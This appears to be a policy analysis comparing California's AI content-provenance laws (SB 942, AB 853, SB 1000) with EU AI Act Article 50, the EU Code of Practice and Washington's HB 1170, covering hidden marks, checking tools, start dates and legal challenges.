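The European Union's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of its transparency duties, and AB 853 moved the California Act's start to the same day. A legal commentary on LexBlog (2025) says the purpose was to align the two laws. Piedmont Exedra gives the same reason and a second one, to give AI companies more time to adapt their products. The date supports alignment with the EU as a reason, because most new California laws start on 1 January and nothing in the state's calendar explains 2 August.

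The official documents are less clear about why the date changed. The Senate's final analysis of AB 853 reports the new date without explaining it. Neither the analysis nor Governor Newsom's signing message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), mentions Europe. Newsom wrote that some stakeholders still expected practical problems, including harm to users' privacy, and he encouraged the legislature to pass a follow-up bill in 2026 "before the law takes effect". Under the old date, the provider duties would have begun before legislators could pass anything that year. The delay therefore matched Europe's timing and also gave legislators time to make the changes Newsom wanted.

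The price was 213 days in which large AI companies owed Californians neither hidden marks nor a checking tool.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for *providers*, which make AI systems available, and *deployers*, which use them. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The duty applies however many users a provider has.

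The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For example, if a German travel company posted a realistic AI picture of a flooded Sacramento street as though it were real, it would have to tell viewers that the picture was AI-generated by the time they first saw it. Under the California Act, the company could post the picture without a visible label, although from 2027 a large platform would have to show a notice if it found a standard mark in the picture.

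Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

The deepfake disclosure is mandatory, unlike SB 942's visible label. Scammers will ignore the rule, but advertisers and political parties that can be identified have more to lose by breaking it.

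### Europe then moved part of its own deadline

The two laws were imperfectly aligned from the first day. On 19 November 2025, five weeks after Newsom signed AB 853, the European Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the transparency duties were due to begin.

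The regulation gave providers more time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to the trade publication Net Influencer (2026). Newer systems got no extra time, and the deepfake duty kept its August date.

For four months, the maker of a popular generator launched in 2025 had to mark its pictures under California law but not yet under EU law. California had delayed its law by seven months to start on the same day as Europe, but for existing generators it started alone. The mismatch probably cost companies little, since they could use the marks they had built for California in Europe too. But it is a good reason not to tie a state law to a date that another government can change. If California had followed Europe a second time, makers of existing generators would not have had to mark their pictures in either place until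 December.

### The Code of Practice and SB 1000

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to mark files, since Article 50 doesn't specify a method. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 50 is mandatory for everyone it covers. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies must justify their own methods to national authorities one by one. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

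| Subject | Code of Practice | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Normally two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark | No set number of layers, but the mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove where feasible |
| Text | Watermark on passages of 200 tokens or more (about 150 English words) | No mark |
| Details in the mark | Whether AI made or changed the content, with a time stamp where time information is available; names only encouraged | Provider, system and version, time and date, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
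| Checking tool | Free, though smaller companies may charge for very heavy use | Free |
| Files that people submit | Delete immediately after checking | No general duty to delete |
| Visible label | Providers encouraged to offer one; deployers must label deepfakes | None |

The Code is clearer than SB 1000 about hidden marks. It states that no single technique is currently good enough for most content, so signatories must use two unless they prove that one works at least as well. Under SB 1000, each provider must decide whether a C2PA manifest alone is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and a court could later disagree.

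California requires more information in the mark than the Code does. A company that did only what the Code makes compulsory could leave out its system's name and version, which would break the California Act. A watermark that linked to all the details California wants would not satisfy the Code on its own, because the Code requires two layers of marking. A provider can meet the stricter rule on each point by putting California's details in a signed manifest and adding a watermark, then use that design everywhere. This weakens the argument that California had to match Europe for companies to build one system.

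The Code's rules on checking tools are better than California's in several ways. SB 1000 lets companies share a tool but doesn't make them do it. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together. They can use:

- a common access method that sends a file to the right detectors
- a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use
- a shared tool that any signatory can join
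- another solution that works comparably well

If the flooded-street picture carried a signpost, a viewer's software could use it to identify the right company's decoder and send the picture there, without trying every other company's tool.

The Code also addresses a complaint TechNet made about SB 1000. Under the Code, companies are to delete submitted files at once but may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to stop abuse. California has neither rule, so a company in Europe has a clearer basis for keeping the data it needs to trace someone attacking its watermark, and a person who submits a picture there has more assurance that the company won't keep it.

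Signatories to the Code must test their marks before release against screenshots, crops, photographs of screens and deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content. SB 1000 does not require testing. However, the Code sets no passing score, and companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

The Code also forbids signatories to sell or promote tools for defeating hidden marks. Wicks's AB 853 included a broader ban until September 2025. The European ban will stop few people, because a business that sells watermark removers is unlikely to sign.

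The Act and the Code have diverged most on visible labels. Under the Code, deployers should mark a deepfake with an icon containing the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, where people will notice it without clicking. For audio, a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning is enough. The Code also encourages providers to let users add a label "at their own discretion", an option very similar to the one SB 1000 deleted.

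### Did California help to write the Code?

Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, the three experts who led the Code's work on marking and detection, said that the California Act played an "instrumental role in helping us define and negotiate the rules". They know better than almost anyone how the Code was drafted. But their statement appeared in Senator Josh Becker's own press release, where nobody would expect criticism, and it doesn't name any rule that came from California.

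SB 942 can't have inspired Article 50, because the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, before California's legislature had passed the bill. It could have influenced the Code, since work on that began in September 2025, a year after Newsom signed SB 942.

Several of the Code's details resemble SB 942. The Code includes a free public checker, which SB 942 had made compulsory; Article 50 requires detectable output but doesn't mention a checker. The Code encourages companies to record the names of the provider and the system, and says they may add a version number. SB 942 required all three. Both include an optional visible label. The Code also uses SB 942's figure of 1,000,000 monthly users, as the size below which a company may charge heavy users of its checker.

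These resemblances make the chairs' claim believable but don't prove it. A million is a round number that drafters could have chosen independently, and seven AI companies had promised marks and checking tools at the White House in 2023, before either law existed. The European Commission notes that more than 187 participants took part in the drafting, over three rounds of consultation. The word "negotiate" may be the most informative part of the chairs' statement, because a company could hardly tell European drafters that a free checker was impossible when California already required it to build one. That would make the Act useful as a precedent even if nobody copied its text.

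The chairs praised the Act as it stood before SB 1000. Anything they borrowed from California came from SB 942 and perhaps AB 853, and may have included the visible-label option that Becker was then trying to repeal.

### Washington State copied the Act, then cut most of it

Washington copied much of SB 942 in House Bill 1170 while California was still revising the law. Governor Bob Ferguson had asked legislators for a bill against AI-generated misinformation, according to *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026). The version that the state House passed by 56 to 37 on 13 February 2026 followed SB 942 closely, with a free detection tool, a hidden mark containing almost the same details, a duty to revoke licences and an optional visible label. It covered only developers that trained very large models and had annual revenue above $500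 million.

The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) records that supporters told a House committee the state's bill was modelled on California's. Critics objected that California was already reconsidering its law and argued that watermarks could give people a false sense of security.

The state Senate then removed the detection tool, the visible label and the detailed contents of the hidden mark from the bill. It passed the shorter bill 46 to 3 on 4 March, the House agreed 55 to 38 a week later, and Ferguson signed it on 24 March. The law takes effect on 1 February 2027, eleven months earlier than the House had planned.

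CITED was therefore mistaken when it told California legislators that Washington had just passed a bill with visible labels. The House version had them, but the final law doesn't.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), as enacted, covers consumer AI generators with more than 1,000,000 monthly users. It requires them to include provenance data in images, video and audio, as far as this is "commercially and technically reasonable". The data must let a user assess whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content. The provider must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove, and following a common standard such as C2PA is enough. A manifest that anyone can strip therefore meets this requirement but probably fails California's. Only Washington's attorney general can enforce the law.

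California's revision gave opponents an argument, but business lobbying probably mattered more. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) reports that the trade group dropped its opposition after working on the bill with other business groups, including TechNet, and the bill's main sponsor, Representative Clyde Shavers.

Adopting Washington's text for the sake of uniformity would have weakened California's Act, because viewers would have lost the checking tool and small generators would have stayed outside the law. Becker kept the tool and extended the Act to small generators. He also rejected the exemption for business customers that TechNet requested in June 2026, although Washington had enacted one three months earlier.

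### Federal rules and the courts

In 2024, the industry groups opposing SB 942 wanted California to leave labelling to the federal government, which had still not taken it on two years later. David Evan Harris of CITED told Piedmont Exedra in August 2026 that Washington, D.C. was "abdicating responsibility for this" while California and the EU moved ahead. According to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met President Trump in late September, while Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI bills to sign, and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation. This suggests that if California had waited for a federal rule, Californians would have had only the companies' voluntary promises.

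Federal proposals to override state AI laws don't seem to have shaped the Act. The Senate's final analysis of AB 853 and the Assembly committee's June 2026 analysis of SB 1000 don't mention any, and neither do SB 1000's findings.

Legal proceedings have blocked two related California laws, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, and AB 2839 banned people from distributing some deceptively altered election material. The committee's analysis mentions no challenge to the AI Transparency Act.

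The Act is harder to challenge under the First Amendment because it doesn't ban any picture, and its marking duty is the same whatever the picture shows. But it forces companies to attach information to what their systems produce, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Opponents of Washington's bill, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, raised this problem before the Senate shortened the text. They said the bill went beyond the legal framework for commercial speech, which gives governments more room to require factual disclosures.

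A hidden record of a system's name and the time is about as factual as a disclosure can be. A mandatory visible label, like the one in the March 2024 draft of SB 942, would probably be easier to challenge in court because it changes what the audience sees. California's official reasons for giving up visible labels were forgery and confusion, not the risk of a lawsuit, and the legislature had already made the label optional in 2024.

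### Whose wording is in SB 1000?

Europe's influence is clear in the start date but much less clear in the text. SB 1000 resembles Article 50 in places. It covers providers of any size, extends the marking duty to altered content, requires marks to be compliant or "interoperable" with industry standards, and limits the whole duty to what is technically feasible. Becker was in touch with European officials, and he said in his August press release that the bill would strengthen interoperability with "emerging international standards".

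The main changes can also be explained as fixes to problems that SB 942 and AB 853 had left. SB 1000's findings, in the text that CalMatters reproduces, call for widely accepted technical standards and don't mention the EU. Becker also moved away from the EU's approach to cost. Article 50 lets providers take the cost of marking into account, whereas SB 1000 deleted the word "reasonable" from the limit on what the mark must convey.

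The timing also makes direct borrowing from the final Code unlikely. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, one day after the amendments that gave SB 1000 most of its final shape. Becker may have known earlier drafts, but the August amendments didn't add a second layer of marking, a signpost or an exception for security data.

Washington's law is a closer match on one point, the exemption for minor edits. All of California's examples appear in Washington's list in the same order, from brightness and contrast to background noise in audio. Washington adds only "applying filters" and "resampling", and an earlier draft of SB 1000 also included "resampling". The two legislatures almost certainly worked from a common text, or one copied the other. TechNet was involved with both bills, but nothing shows that it wrote the list.

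Washington's version exempts an edit on the list only if it doesn't significantly change the "perceived content or meaning". California's has no such condition, so using AI to crop an attacker out of a photograph of a fight could require a mark in Washington but not in California.
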